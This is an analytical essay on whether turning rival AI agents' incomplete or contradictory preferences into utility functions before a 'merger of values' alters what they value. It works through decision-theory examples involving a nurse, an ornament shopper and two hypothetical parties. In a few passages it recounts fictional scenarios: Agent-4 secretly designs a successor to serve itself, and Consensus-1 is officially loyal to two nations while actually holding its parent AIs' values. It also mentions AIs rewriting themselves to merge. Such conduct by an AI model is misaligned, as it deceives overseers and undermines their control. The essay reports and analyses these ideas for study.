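# Does making rival agents' values coherent before a merger change what they value?

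## What is a merger of values, and why would it ask for utility functions?

A merger of values is a proposed agreement between two AI agents whose goals conflict. The agents give all their resources to one successor agent, which they design to serve both sets of values, instead of fighting over those resources or trading them. So far, such mergers exist only in theory and in fiction. The theory draws on decision theory, which studies how an agent's choices should follow from its beliefs and preferences, and on informal writing about how very capable AI systems might deal with one another.

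Most versions of the proposal need each party to supply a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome such that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected number. An option's expected number is the average of its possible outcomes' numbers, each counted in proportion to its probability. The successor then tries to maximise a weighted combination of the two functions.

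Many agents, including people, have no utility function. They may never have ranked some pairs of options, or their rankings may contradict one another. Before such an agent can join a merger of this kind, someone has to replace its actual preferences with ones that a single utility function can represent. This step, called coherentizing, may be harmless, or it may change what the agent values before bargaining begins.

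### From trading to merging

The computer engineer Wei Dai, in *trade or merge?* (2008), began with two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these costs but adds agency costs, the losses that arise when a firm's managers do not fully share its owners' aims.

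Dai argued that AIs face the same choice, but that merging has fewer drawbacks for them. Two AIs could create a third that tries to optimise a weighted average of their utility functions, and transfer all their information and physical assets to it. The new AI would have no private aims, so the agency costs would not recur, and the original AIs would need to check it only once, while building it. Dai suggested that, if this is right, any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single agent. Minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves could get much the same result if each adopted the common utility function and someone, perhaps a trusted third party, could verify and enforce the agreement.

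The blogger Scott Alexander illustrated the idea with two AIs. Humans build one that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. War would waste resources and might leave the winner too weak to resist a third party. Both AIs can also predict who would win, which makes fighting pointless. If they agree that the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of victory, they can both rewrite themselves as an agreed successor that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. Alexander called this a values handshake.

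Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed* notes that Alexander published the post on April Fool's Day, but its commentator takes the post seriously and finds its account of values handshakes basically accurate. The commentator doubts Alexander's larger suggestion that superintelligences everywhere would join one pact, since two of them might merge only with each other.

Two fictional forecasts show how a merger differs from a treaty. In *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, the leading American and Chinese AIs arrange for a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, to replace them both. It officially serves both countries but actually inherits the values of its two parent AIs. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), three AIs divide outer space 50-25-25 and design a new AI to enforce the division. Under this treaty, they don't have to combine their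 values. Each party uses its share as it likes, however incoherent its preferences are, so the question of making them coherent need not come up.

### What a utility function requires

In decision theory, a utility function is only a way of recording preferences, including preferences between gambles, and not a measure of pleasure or happiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with three holidays. You prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To find out where Bangkok falls between the other two, we offer you a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until you find the lottery exactly as good as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

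John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in 1944 which preferences allow this treatment. There are four conditions:

- Completeness. For any two options, the agent either prefers one of them or regards the two as exactly equal.
- Transitivity. If the agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then it finds C at least as good as A.
- Continuity. If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. No outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse every chance of it, however small.
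- Independence. If the agent finds B at least as good as A, it still does so when someone mixes the same chance of some third outcome into both.

An agent has a utility function if and only if its preferences meet all four conditions. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and the size of the unit.

Each of the conditions can be disputed. Many people say that they would not accept any chance of death for ten dollars, which would violate continuity, although the same people would risk crossing a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence is easier to dispute. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so independence requires the same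 preference in each, and no utility function fits both answers.

### Combining two utility functions

A small sum shows what the weights do. Let each AI's utility be the number of its favourite objects, in trillions, and let the successor maximise

U = 0.6 × paperclips + 0.4 × thumbtacks.

The two AIs control two planets. The ore on the first can become 10 trillion paperclips or 4 trillion thumbtacks. The ore on the second can become 4 trillion paperclips or 10 trillion thumbtacks. On the first planet, paperclips score 0.6 × 10 = 6 and thumbtacks score 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so the successor makes paperclips. On the second, paperclips score 2.4 and thumbtacks score 4, so it makes thumbtacks, for a total of 10 trillion of each. If the rivals had split each planet in half and worked separately, each would have ended with 7 trillion of its preferred item.

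The weight of 0.6 does not guarantee 60% of the output. Here the output was split evenly, and on a planet whose ore suits both objects equally well, the successor would make only paperclips. Alexander's "60-40 mix" therefore describes a weighted sum only loosely. Dai noticed a related problem within two months. His *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008) describes mergers that two AIs would accept but that no weighted sum can express.

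The choice of units matters as much as the choice of weights. Multiplying every number in the thumbtack AI's function by ten leaves its preferences unchanged, since the unit was arbitrary. But thumbtacks on the first planet now score 16 instead of 1.6, so the successor makes thumbtacks there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that utility functions alone give no common scale between two agents. Even perfectly coherent parties have to agree on a scale before a weight means anything.

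### The reasons for asking

The first reason for wanting utility functions is that they can be added. A weighted sum of two utility functions is also a utility function, so the successor can use it to decide every choice, including gambles. A ranking alone is not enough to compare gambles. Suppose someone numbers four outcomes 0, 2, 4 and 5 only to show their order. A coin toss between the outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and a toss between those numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the order the same but raises the second average to 5, so the second toss now ranks higher. Averages can be used to compare gambles only if the numbers already reflect attitudes to risk.

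The AI researcher Andrew Critch started from the same formula in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017). Two players, who may be individuals, companies or states, consider building a machine to act for both of them, and they bargain over how much it will prioritise each. The natural way to model the machine's goal is as a weighted sum of the players' utility functions, and a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports this. But Critch found that the weighted sum is generally not efficient when the players hold different beliefs.

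The second reason is that an explicit utility function makes the merger easier to verify. Dai thought it much easier to confirm that a new AI will optimise an agreed function than to prove what code an existing AI is running. If a party offers only half-settled priorities, its rival has little to check the successor against. The handover needs watching even when the function is agreed, and the background notes to *AI 2027* describe each side monitoring the other while the new system replaces the old ones. If one side breaks the deal when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the compromise AI.

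The third reason to ask for utility functions is stability. An agent that can modify itself will judge a proposed change by its current utility function, and adopting a different function will usually look worse by that measure. The agent therefore has a reason to keep its current function unless others would reward it for changing. An agent with contradictory preferences may approve a change to itself today and reverse it tomorrow, so a rival would have good reason to hesitate before making an agreement with it.

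Dai later argued in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that the ability to merge is likely to be an important part of an AI's competitiveness. Agents with a clean, separable utility function would then have an advantage over agents without one, so competition could give a party with untidy preferences another reason to tidy them.

These reasons explain why a utility function is convenient for a merger, but they do not show that the party had one to begin with. Adam Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* examines a separate argument, that sufficiently advanced AIs would behave as if maximising expected utility in any case. Some enthusiasts for merging also reply that nobody needs to write the function down, because engineers could isolate the part of each neural network that encodes it and have the successor optimise a weighted average of the two outputs. This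 assumes that each network contains a single function that can be isolated.

*AI 2027* depicts an AI for which that assumption fails. Agent-4, the American system that secretly designs its own successor, has many conflicting drives and must ask which are its "real" goals and which are urges it does not endorse. It postpones the question and gives its successor, Agent-5, the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 later strikes the deal with its Chinese counterpart. The story is fiction and proves nothing about real systems, but it shows how an agent with conflicting drives might enter a merger through a representative with a single goal, without settling its own values.

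### Gaps

A party can lack a utility function because its preferences are incomplete. Preferences are incomplete if they have at least one gap, which is a pair of options that the party neither ranks nor regards as exactly equal.

Suppose a nurse has two job offers, one on a children's ward near her parents and one on a hospital ship. She prefers neither, but she would not call them equal. If they were exactly equal to her, she would prefer the ward job once its pay rose by £100 a year. She agrees that the extra money makes the ward job better than it was, but she still cannot rank it against the ship.

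Mandler (2025) makes the distinction precise. An agent is indifferent between two options when exactly the same things are better than each of them, and exactly the same things are worse. The nurse fails this condition because the improved ward job is better than the original ward job but not better than the ship. Mandler shows that this definition is equivalent to a test with trades, in which an agent has a gap if swapping one unranked option for another makes a harmful sequence of trades possible. If the nurse starts with the improved ward job, she can swap it for the ship and then swap the ship for the original ward job, since she never ranks what she gets below what she gives up. She ends up £100 a year worse off. If she were indifferent between the ship and the original ward job, she would have refused the first swap as a loss.

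Some economists define preference as whatever an agent chooses, which leaves no gaps, because the nurse must choose something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists instead treat preference as a judgement that explains choice, and many of them deny that rationality requires a judgement about every pair. This matters for mergers because anyone who reconstructs a party's values purely from its past choices will record a ranking wherever the party had a gap, without noticing.

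### Contradictions

Other parties have too many preferences to fit a utility function. The simplest case is preferences that form a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a shopper who compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is nicer and the other balls are equally attractive. She prefers box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue one. Each comparison is sensible, but together they leave her with no best box, and no assignment of numbers can make 1 higher than 2, 2 higher than 3, and 3 higher than 1.

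The standard argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She has lost thirty cents and owns the stamp she started with. The argument assumes that she will always pay some amount for the next swap, however much she has already spent, so it doesn't apply to a collector who stops paying after one round.

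The two popular answers to the $2,400 gambles above also count as a contradiction. Someone who gives both answers has preferences with no circle and no gap, but no utility function fits both answers.

### Completion, repair and three tests

A completion is a ranking or utility function that fills the gaps in a party's preferences and keeps every ranking the party already held. For example, it might put the ship above both versions of the ward job. A repair is a consistent ranking made from contradictory preferences, and it must drop at least one of them. It might discard the shopper's preference for box 3 over box 1, leaving box 1 first, box 2 second and box 3 last. A party with gaps and contradictions needs both. Stuart Armstrong has proposed a method for building a single utility function from a person's partial and conflicting preferences.

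How much completing a party's preferences changes them depends on the kind of gap being filled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences distinguishes gaps with one resolution, which the party would reach with more information or reflection, from gaps with several possible resolutions and gaps with none. An example of the last kind is choosing between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda, for someone who can find no basis for comparing the two. Filling a gap of the first kind describes something already true of the party. With the other two kinds, whoever fills the gap supplies an answer that the party's values did not contain.

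The question of whether coherentizing has changed what a party values is therefore too coarse for a single yes-or-no answer, so we split it into three tests.

1. Does the result keep every ranking the party held? A completion always passes this ranking test, and a repair always fails it.
2. Does the result keep the gaps? Every single utility function fails this gap test if the party had any gaps, because two numbers are always either equal or unequal. Only a result that leaves some pairs unranked can pass.
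3. Would the party endorse the result? Neither definition settles this one.

Scoring each gap as a tie is not a way to pass the gap test, as the nurse's case shows. If the original ward job and the improved one both tie with the ship, they also tie with each other. But she prefers the one with the extra £100. So at most one of her two gaps can become a tie, and the other has to become a preference she never had.

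The endorsement test can give a different result from the other two. Once someone points out the circle, the ornament shopper may gladly give up one of her comparisons and feel that the repaired ranking is what she meant all along. The person who cannot weigh the pyramids against the panda may reject any completion that ranks them, even if it keeps all her other preferences. The result also depends on when the party is asked. An agent that has already adopted its new utility function will judge the change by that function and very likely approve. The answer that counts is the one the party gives before the change, with enough explanation to understand what it would be agreeing to.

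## How many utility functions fit the same values?

Someone has to choose a completion to show a party before the party can endorse it. A party with even a few gaps in its preferences has many completions, and for every pair of options it hasn't ranked, some completions rank one option higher and some rank the other higher. No completion exists if the party's preferences contradict each other, so someone has to choose a way to repair them instead.

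### Filling the gaps one at a time

Edward Szpilrajn proved in *Sur l'extension de l'ordre partiel* (1930) that every ranking with gaps has at least one completion. The nurse can fill one gap at a time by taking any unranked pair, putting one option above the other, and adding whatever rankings follow. If she puts the hospital ship above the improved ward job, for example, she must also put it above the original ward job, because she already prefers the improved job to the original. The new ranking cannot contradict an old one, because her old preferences would have to place the improved ward job above the ship, directly or through a chain of other options, and then she would already have ranked the pair. She can repeat this until no gaps remain.

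With infinitely many options, this process never finishes, and the proof relies on a form of the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many arbitrary selections at once. *Order Extension and Szpilrajn's Theorem* (Zeller and Stevens, 2025) gives a machine-checked proof of a more general version, in which the original ranking may also contain ties.

The nurse could equally have ranked the ship below the improved ward job. Dushnik and Miller (1941) state in *Partially Ordered Sets* that for any unranked pair, one completion of the ranking puts the first option higher and another puts the second higher. Consistency therefore never settles how to fill a gap, but it does limit how someone can fill the remaining gaps afterwards.

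### Counting the completions

The nurse has three options and two gaps. The ship can rank above both ward jobs, between them or below both, which gives three strict orderings. It can also tie with either ward job, which brings the total to five completions.

The number of ways to complete a partial ranking grows quickly. Suppose a party has ranked five wilderness projects from best to worst and five research projects from best to worst, but has never compared a wilderness project with a research project. Completing this ranking without ties means choosing which five of the ten places go to the wilderness projects. There are 252 ways to do that, or 1,683 completions if ties are allowed. If the party has ranked none of the ten projects, there are 3,628,800 strict orderings (10 × 9 × 8 × ... × 1), or more than 102 million orderings if ties are allowed. *Best Complete Approximations of Preference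 Relations* (Nishimura and Ok, 2023) looks for the completion closest to the original ranking, and warns that the number of possible completions makes this search difficult even with a modest number of options.

The party with two chains of five has 25 unranked pairs, but it may not need to answer 25 questions to rank them. If it decides that its worst wilderness project is better than its best research project, that ranks all 25. If it decides only that its best wilderness project is better than its worst research project, the other 24 remain unranked. So whoever chooses the questions and their order can influence the result, even if the party answers every question itself.

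These counts also understate how many utility functions fit, because a ranking of projects does not determine which gambles between them a party prefers. If the best of the ten projects scores 1 and the worst scores 0, the other eight can have any scores in between that keep them in order. A single ranking therefore fits infinitely many utility functions, unless the party already has preferences between gambles that narrow them down.

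### Recording the gaps with a utility set

A single completion fills the gaps in a ranking without showing where they were. Dushnik and Miller proved that every ranking with gaps can be recovered exactly from some collection of its completions. One option is above another in the original ranking if and only if every completion in the collection places it above the other.

The collection can be very small. For the party with two chains, two orderings are enough, one with all the wilderness projects first and one with all the research projects first. They rank every pair within a chain the same way and all 25 pairs across the chains in opposite ways. Ten unranked projects also need only two orderings, any one of the 3,628,800 possible orderings and its reverse.

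Economists later applied the same idea to utility functions. As McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas recount in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021), von Neumann and Morgenstern had themselves doubted the completeness condition. They imagined representing incomplete preferences with several numbers for each option, but did not develop the idea.

Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) was the first systematic treatment of preferences that leave some options unranked. One of his examples is a person who prefers a cup of cocoa to a gamble with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea. She prefers the gamble when the chances are reversed, but she will not name the exact odds at which the two would be equally good. Aumann doubted that rationality requires her to name them.

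Aumann's theory still used a single utility function, which gives one option a higher number than another whenever the party prefers it. But a higher number does not always reflect a preference, because the function also assigns numbers to options the party has not ranked against each other. As McCarthy and colleagues explain, one function of this kind cannot fully describe incomplete preferences, so later researchers turned to sets of functions.

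A utility set U represents a party's preferences when the following holds for any two lotteries p and q:

p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U.

Here E_p[u] is the expected utility of p under the utility function u. If one function in the set gives p the higher expected utility and another gives q the higher, the party leaves the pair unranked. Kurata and Nakamura (2026) call this reserving judgment in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*. If the set contains only one function, the party ranks every pair and the rule becomes ordinary expected utility.

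Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved in 2004 that such a set exists under conditions close to von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but without completeness. The preferences must still be transitive, satisfy independence and meet a form of continuity. Leonetti's *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) extended the result to lotteries with finitely many prizes drawn from any countable list of outcomes, and showed that it can fail when the possible outcomes are too numerous to list, as the points on a line are.

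The utility set is essentially unique. It still represents the same preferences if we change the unit or zero point of a function in it, or add a weighted sum of its functions with no negative weights. Two sets represent the same preferences if and only if they become identical once we add every function we can reach in these ways, together with the limits of those functions. In this sense, a party with gaps has only one utility set, even though it can have infinitely many completions.

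The meaning of the functions in the set depends on why the party has gaps in its preferences. Leonetti suggests that the party may be unsure of its own future tastes, or may really be several agents who each have a utility function. Nishimura and Ok add that an observer may simply lack data about preferences that are in fact complete. In that last case, one function in the set is the right one and the task is to find it, but if the party is really several agents, choosing one function lets one agent decide for the rest.

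### Two parties and four outcomes

Suppose two AI agents, Party A and Party B, are considering a merger. They care about four possible outcomes, which differ in how much wilderness is protected and how much knowledge is produced.

| Outcome | Wilderness | Knowledge | Party A's utility | Party B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10t |
| Research | 0 | 10 | 1 | 10(1 − t) |
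| Split | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| War | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Party A has complete preferences. It ranks Preserve first, then Split, then Research, then War, and its utilities also determine how it ranks every gamble. A coin flip between Preserve and Research has an expected utility of 3 for A, so A considers it exactly as good as Split.

Party B values wilderness and knowledge but has no fixed exchange rate between them. Its utility set contains the function

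u = t × wilderness + (1 − t) × knowledge

for every t from 0.2 to 0.8. When t is 0.2, a unit of wilderness is worth a quarter of a unit of knowledge. When t is 0.8, it is worth four units. B would therefore give up a unit of wilderness for five units of knowledge, and would refuse to give it up for a fifth of a unit. If someone offers one unit of knowledge for one unit of wilderness, B has a gap.

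*Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) describes a similar person who finds fame and love only roughly comparable. Her weight on each ranges from one third to two thirds, so she cannot rank one unit of fame against one unit of love, but she prefers two units of either to one unit of the other. She also cares about money, but only as a tiebreaker, so no amount of it makes up for losing any fame or love. This violates continuity, so an ordinary utility set cannot represent all her preferences. B's preferences are simpler in this respect.

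Every value of t puts War last, so B prefers each of the other three outcomes to War. It leaves the remaining three pairs unranked. Preserve scores anywhere from 2 to 8 as t rises, Research falls from 8 to 2, and Split always scores 4. The ranking depends on where t lies:

| Value of t | Resulting ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| From 0.2 to just below 0.4 | Research, Split, Preserve, War |
| Between 0.4 and 0.5 | Research, Preserve, Split, War |
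| Between 0.5 and 0.6 | Preserve, Research, Split, War |
| From just above 0.6 to 0.8 | Preserve, Split, Research, War |

Two of the outcomes tie when t is exactly 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6. Someone who sets t to 0.5, for instance, would report that B finds Preserve and Research equally good and prefers both to Split, even though none of this was in B's preferences.

Choosing one of these four rankings still leaves a choice of t. At both t = 0.25 and t = 0.35, B's completed ranking is Research, Split, Preserve, War. But a gamble with a 60% chance of Research and a 40% chance of War scores 4.5 at t = 0.25, which beats Split's 4. At t = 0.35 the gamble scores 3.9, so Split is better. Two completions that rank every sure outcome the same way can therefore lead to different decisions.

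Any value of t strictly between 0.2 and 0.8 passes the ranking test, because it keeps all of B's preferences, but fails the gap test. The two end values also fail the gap test, and they narrowly fail the ranking test. At t = 0.2, Preserve scores 2, and so does a gamble with a 25% chance of Research and a 75% chance of War. Preserve scores higher than the gamble at every higher t, so B prefers it, but the function at t = 0.2 turns this preference into a tie. Together, though, the two end functions record all of B's preferences and pass both tests, since every other function in the set is a weighted average of them.

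### An outcome that no completion would choose

B prefers Split to War but does not rank Split against Preserve or Research. If B had to choose one of these four sure outcomes, it could choose Split, because it considers none of the others better.

Yet Split is not the best outcome under any value of t. Split is at least as good as Preserve only if 4 is at least 10t, which means t is at most 0.4. It is at least as good as Research only if t is at least 0.6. No value of t meets both conditions, so once someone replaces B's utility set with any single function from it, B will never choose Split over both Preserve and Research. Completing B's preferences therefore removes a choice that its actual preferences allowed.

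A defender of completion has a good reply, which is that B should not have wanted Split in the first place. A fair coin flip between Preserve and Research has an expected utility of half of 10t plus half of 10(1 − t), which is 5 whatever t is. Split always scores 4. Every function in B's utility set therefore ranks the coin flip above Split, so B prefers the coin flip even though its preferences are incomplete. The same is true of any gamble between Preserve and Research that gives Preserve a chance between one third and two thirds.

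This also explains why the utility set rules out some orderings that Szpilrajn's theorem allows. If we look only at sure outcomes, B's three unranked options could go in any of six orders above War, and two of those put Split first. A utility function that put Split first would assign it at least as much utility as the coin flip, which contradicts B's preference for the flip, so only the four orders in the table above remain.

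The reply is convincing if B can have the coin flip. If the parties cannot arrange a gamble that both would honour, B has to choose among the four sure outcomes, and it ranks none of them above Split. The reply also depends on independence. Whichever way the coin lands, B gets an outcome that it does not rank above Split. An agent that wanted to be certain of having some wilderness and some knowledge might prefer Split to the coin flip. But no utility set of this form represents that agent's preferences, so they are not the ones we gave B.

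Whether a completion excludes the compromise also depends on the numbers. If Split provided 6 units of each good instead of 4, the coin flip would no longer beat it, and Split would be the best outcome for every t between 0.4 and 0.6.

### Contradictions have no completion

Szpilrajn's method works only if the party's preferences do not already go in a circle. The economist Kotaro Suzumura showed that preferences have a completion unless they contain a circle of options in which each is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better. A circle made entirely of ties does not prevent a completion.

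The shopper with three boxes of ornaments strictly prefers box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3, and box 3 to box 1. A natural way to repair this circle is to change the preferences as little as possible. The most common way to measure the change, which Nishimura and Ok trace to Kemeny and Snell, is to count the pairs on which the old and new preferences disagree.

There are six strict orderings of three boxes. Three of them drop only one of her preferences:

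- Box 1, box 2, box 3 drops her preference for box 3 over box 1.
- Box 2, box 3, box 1 drops her preference for box 1 over box 2.
- Box 3, box 1, box 2 drops her preference for box 2 over box 3.

The other three orderings each drop two preferences, so the three that drop only one tie for the smallest change. Each of those puts a different box first, so whoever breaks the tie decides which box she gets. Treating all three boxes as equal is a larger change because it loses all three preferences. Even if we count each of these losses as only half a reversal, the total change is 1.5 instead of 1.

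Longer circles make the problem worse. If a party's only preferences form a circle of ten options, we can repair the circle by dropping any one of the ten preferences, and each choice puts a different option first.

Choosing a repair by counting how many judgements it changes can also lead to a poor choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one more grain than the cup before. A drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so he considers them equally good, but he prefers the first cup to the last. If we consider only these 1,000 judgements (999 ties and one preference), we can make them consistent by changing any one of them. We could rank one arbitrary cup above the next, or we could drop the preference for unsweetened coffee and call all the cups equal. Each repair changes only one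 judgement, although the drinker may care far more about avoiding a very sweet coffee than about a single grain of sugar.

A repair discards information, just as a completion does. A majority vote among the shopper's three nearest orderings reproduces her circle. Two of the three put box 1 above box 2, two put box 2 above box 3, and two put box 3 above box 1. Leonetti proves more generally that preferences that satisfy independence can be represented exactly by a family of sets of utility functions, even if they are not transitive. One option is at least as good as another if every set in the family contains a function that scores it at least as high. For the shopper, each of the three orderings gets a utility function, and the family consists of the three possible pairs of these functions. Her contradictory preferences can therefore be recorded without any repair, but they still do not determine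 which box she should take.

### Using strength of preference to choose a repair

If the shopper cares more about some of her preferences than others, we might drop the weakest. Suppose she would pay 60p to exchange box 2 for box 1, 20p to exchange box 3 for box 2, and 10p to exchange box 1 for box 3. Her preference for box 3 over box 1 is the weakest, and dropping it replaces the three-way tie with a ranking of box 1 first, box 2 second and box 3 last.

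But the amounts do not fit this ranking any better than the preferences did. If box 1 is worth 60p more than box 2, and box 2 is worth 20p more than box 3, then box 1 should be worth 80p more than box 3, but she says it is worth 10p less. The discrepancy is 90p, which is also how much a trader could take from her by leading her through one full cycle of trades. To get a utility function, someone has to decide which amounts to change, and by how much.

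One standard method makes the sum of the squared changes as small as possible. This divides the 90p equally, lowering each amount by 30p. Box 1 is now worth 30p more than box 2, but the 20p preference for box 2 over box 3 becomes a 10p preference for box 3 over box 2. The ranking is box 1, box 3, box 2, which drops two of her original preferences. If we add up the changes without squaring them, the total is the same however we divide the 90p between the three amounts. We could take it all from any one preference, so the three nearest orderings tie again.

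Preference strengths can therefore break the tie only with a further rule for using them, and reasonable rules give different results. The strengths also need a common unit. Pence may work for ornaments, but a party with contradictory preferences about wilderness, knowledge and peace may have no single good it can use to measure the strength of them all. The usual way to measure strength without money is to offer lotteries between a best option and a worst one, as with the three holidays. In a circle of three, each option is better than one of the others and worse than the other, so there is no best or worst option to use in the lotteries.

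## Can any rule choose among them without taking a side?

Two parties planning a merger could try to avoid arguing over completions by agreeing on a rule that picks one automatically. The rule needs some basis for filling the gaps a party left, and it takes a side if that basis is a judgement the party never made, such as an exchange rate between two values or a preference for caution.

### The completion that changes the fewest choices

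A modest-sounding rule is to pick the completion closest to the party's actual preferences. Nishimura and Ok measure closeness by looking at choices. Take any menu, meaning any selection of the available options. The party could choose an option from the menu as long as it doesn't prefer something else there. A completion may allow different choices from the same menu. The distance between the party's preferences R and a completion C adds up these differences:

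D(R, C) = Σ |M(S, R) △ M(S, C)|, summed over all menus S.

M(S, R) is the set of options the party could choose from menu S, M(S, C) is the set the completion allows, and △ gives the options that belong to only one of the two sets.

The nurse would never choose the original ward job when the improved one is available. She could choose the hospital ship from any menu that includes it, and she could choose the original job when the ship is the only alternative. If we rank the ship equal to the improved job, she can no longer choose the original job over the ship. That changes one menu, so the distance is 1. If we instead rank the ship equal to the original job, she can no longer choose the ship when the improved job is available. That changes two menus, one with the original job and one without, so the distance is 2.

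| Completion, best first | Changed choices | Changed comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ship and improved ward job tied, original ward job | 1 | 3 |
| Improved ward job, ship and original ward job tied | 2 | 3 |
| Ship, improved ward job, original ward job | 3 | 2 |
| Improved ward job, ship, original ward job | 3 | 2 |
| Improved ward job, original ward job, ship | 3 | 2 |

The last column counts changed comparisons regardless of menus, as we did for the shopper's boxes. Placing the ship strictly above or below a ward job adds one judgement of the form "x is at least as good as y", and a tie adds two. The three strict orderings, with the ship first, second or last, are therefore equally close. Nishimura and Ok show that, by this measure, every completion that fills the gaps without ties is among the nearest, so the measure cannot be used to choose between them.

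Counting changed choices gives a single answer for the nurse, but that answer includes a judgement she never made. It values the ship at exactly £100 a year more than the original ward job, because £100 is the size of the improvement. If the improvement were £500 and she still could not rank the improved job against the ship, the same rule would value the ship at £500 more. Because she has not compared the ship with anything, nothing beats it and she could choose it from every menu. A completion can match that only by ranking the ship first.

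The rule also counts every menu equally, although the nurse may never face most of them. If the choice between the original ward job and the ship counted three times as much as any other, the first two distances in the table would become 3 and 2, and the second completion would be closer than the first. *On the Weighted Top-Difference Distance* (2024) studies a family of these distances with different weights. It leaves open whether people could gain by misreporting their preferences when a group uses such a distance to combine its members' rankings, which would matter to rivals negotiating a merger.

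Adding options that the nurse would never choose can change the result too. Suppose the hospital offers three lesser ward jobs instead of one. The nurse prefers the improved job to each of them, but has not ranked them against one another or against the ship. In an example from Nishimura and Ok with this structure, the nearest completion ties the ship with the lesser jobs at the bottom. With two lesser jobs, the top and bottom placements are equally near. A rival that controlled the list of options could therefore move the ship from joint first to joint last without changing any of the nurse's preferences.

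In many other cases, the nearest completion ranks every option that nothing beats joint first, then ranks the unbeaten options among the rest joint second, and so on. *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (2025) uses the same method in planning because working with a utility set takes much more computation. The paper presents these ranks as a shortcut for finding certain strategies, not as a replacement for the utility set. Like Aumann's single utility function, the ranks preserve every preference but do not show where the gaps in the preferences were.

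When a party cares about two values, the recipe can create an exchange rate between them. Suppose a party grades wilderness and knowledge from 1 to 5, and ranks one outcome above another only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. Nishimura and Ok prove that the nearest completion ranks outcomes by the sum of the two grades. One step of wilderness is then worth one step of knowledge, so whoever decides how many hectares make a step also decides how much knowledge a hectare is worth. The same recipe ranks sets of freedoms by how many freedoms each contains. Nishimura and Ok warn that this result doesn't justify counting when there are reasons to think some items matter more than others.

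The recipe gives Party B a worse result. It ranks B's four sure outcomes with Preserve, Research and Split tied and War below them. This ranking reproduces every choice B could make among the four, so the distance is zero. But B prefers a coin flip between Preserve and Research to Split, and no utility function that ties those three outcomes can rank the coin flip above Split. The nearest completion of the sure outcomes therefore makes B give up a preference about gambles. If we list the coin flip as a fifth option, it ties for first with Preserve and Research, and Split drops to fourth.

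A party that ranks nothing could choose anything from any menu. Its nearest completion ties every option, again at a distance of zero. Nishimura and Ok accept this result because neither the party nor its completion gives any guidance about choices. For a merger, however, treating the two as equivalent is a serious mistake. A party that cannot decide between its options may care a great deal about all of them, but a utility function that gives every outcome the same number has no influence on how a weighted sum ranks those outcomes.

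### Averaging over the utility set

Party B's utility set contains one function for every t from 0.2 to 0.8, and averaging them seems to give each equal influence. The average passes the ranking test, and if we spread the weight evenly over t, it is the function at t = 0.5.

But we could label each function by its exchange rate instead of t. This rate is the number of units of knowledge that one unit of wilderness is worth. The rates run from 0.25 to 4, and 80% of that range lies above 1, where wilderness counts for more. Spreading the weight evenly over the rates therefore favours wilderness, while spreading it evenly over their inverses favours knowledge.

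| What we spread evenly | Average t | Resulting ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| The weight t | 0.50 | Preserve and Research tied, Split, War |
| Knowledge per unit of wilderness | 0.63 | Preserve, Split, Research, War |
| Wilderness per unit of knowledge | 0.37 | Research, Split, Preserve, War |

The scale of each function also matters. The average of just the two end functions is also the function at t = 0.5. Multiplying the function at t = 0.2 by ten does not change the preferences it represents, but the average of the two then gives Research 41, Split 22 and Preserve 14.

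The geometric mean is a better average. For B's two extreme exchange rates, it is √(0.25 × 4) = 1, whichever way round we state the rates. It also gives the same rate whatever units we use. If we measured knowledge in half-units, the rates would run from 0.5 to 8 and their geometric mean would be 2 half-units, or 1 unit, as before.

This rule is weak because it depends only on B's most extreme rates. If B became less sure how much wilderness might be worth, and its upper limit rose from 4 to 16, the geometric mean would double. B's completed preferences would then put Preserve first and Research third, even though B had no new reason to favour wilderness. A party that knew the rule in advance could get the same effect by exaggerating its gap.

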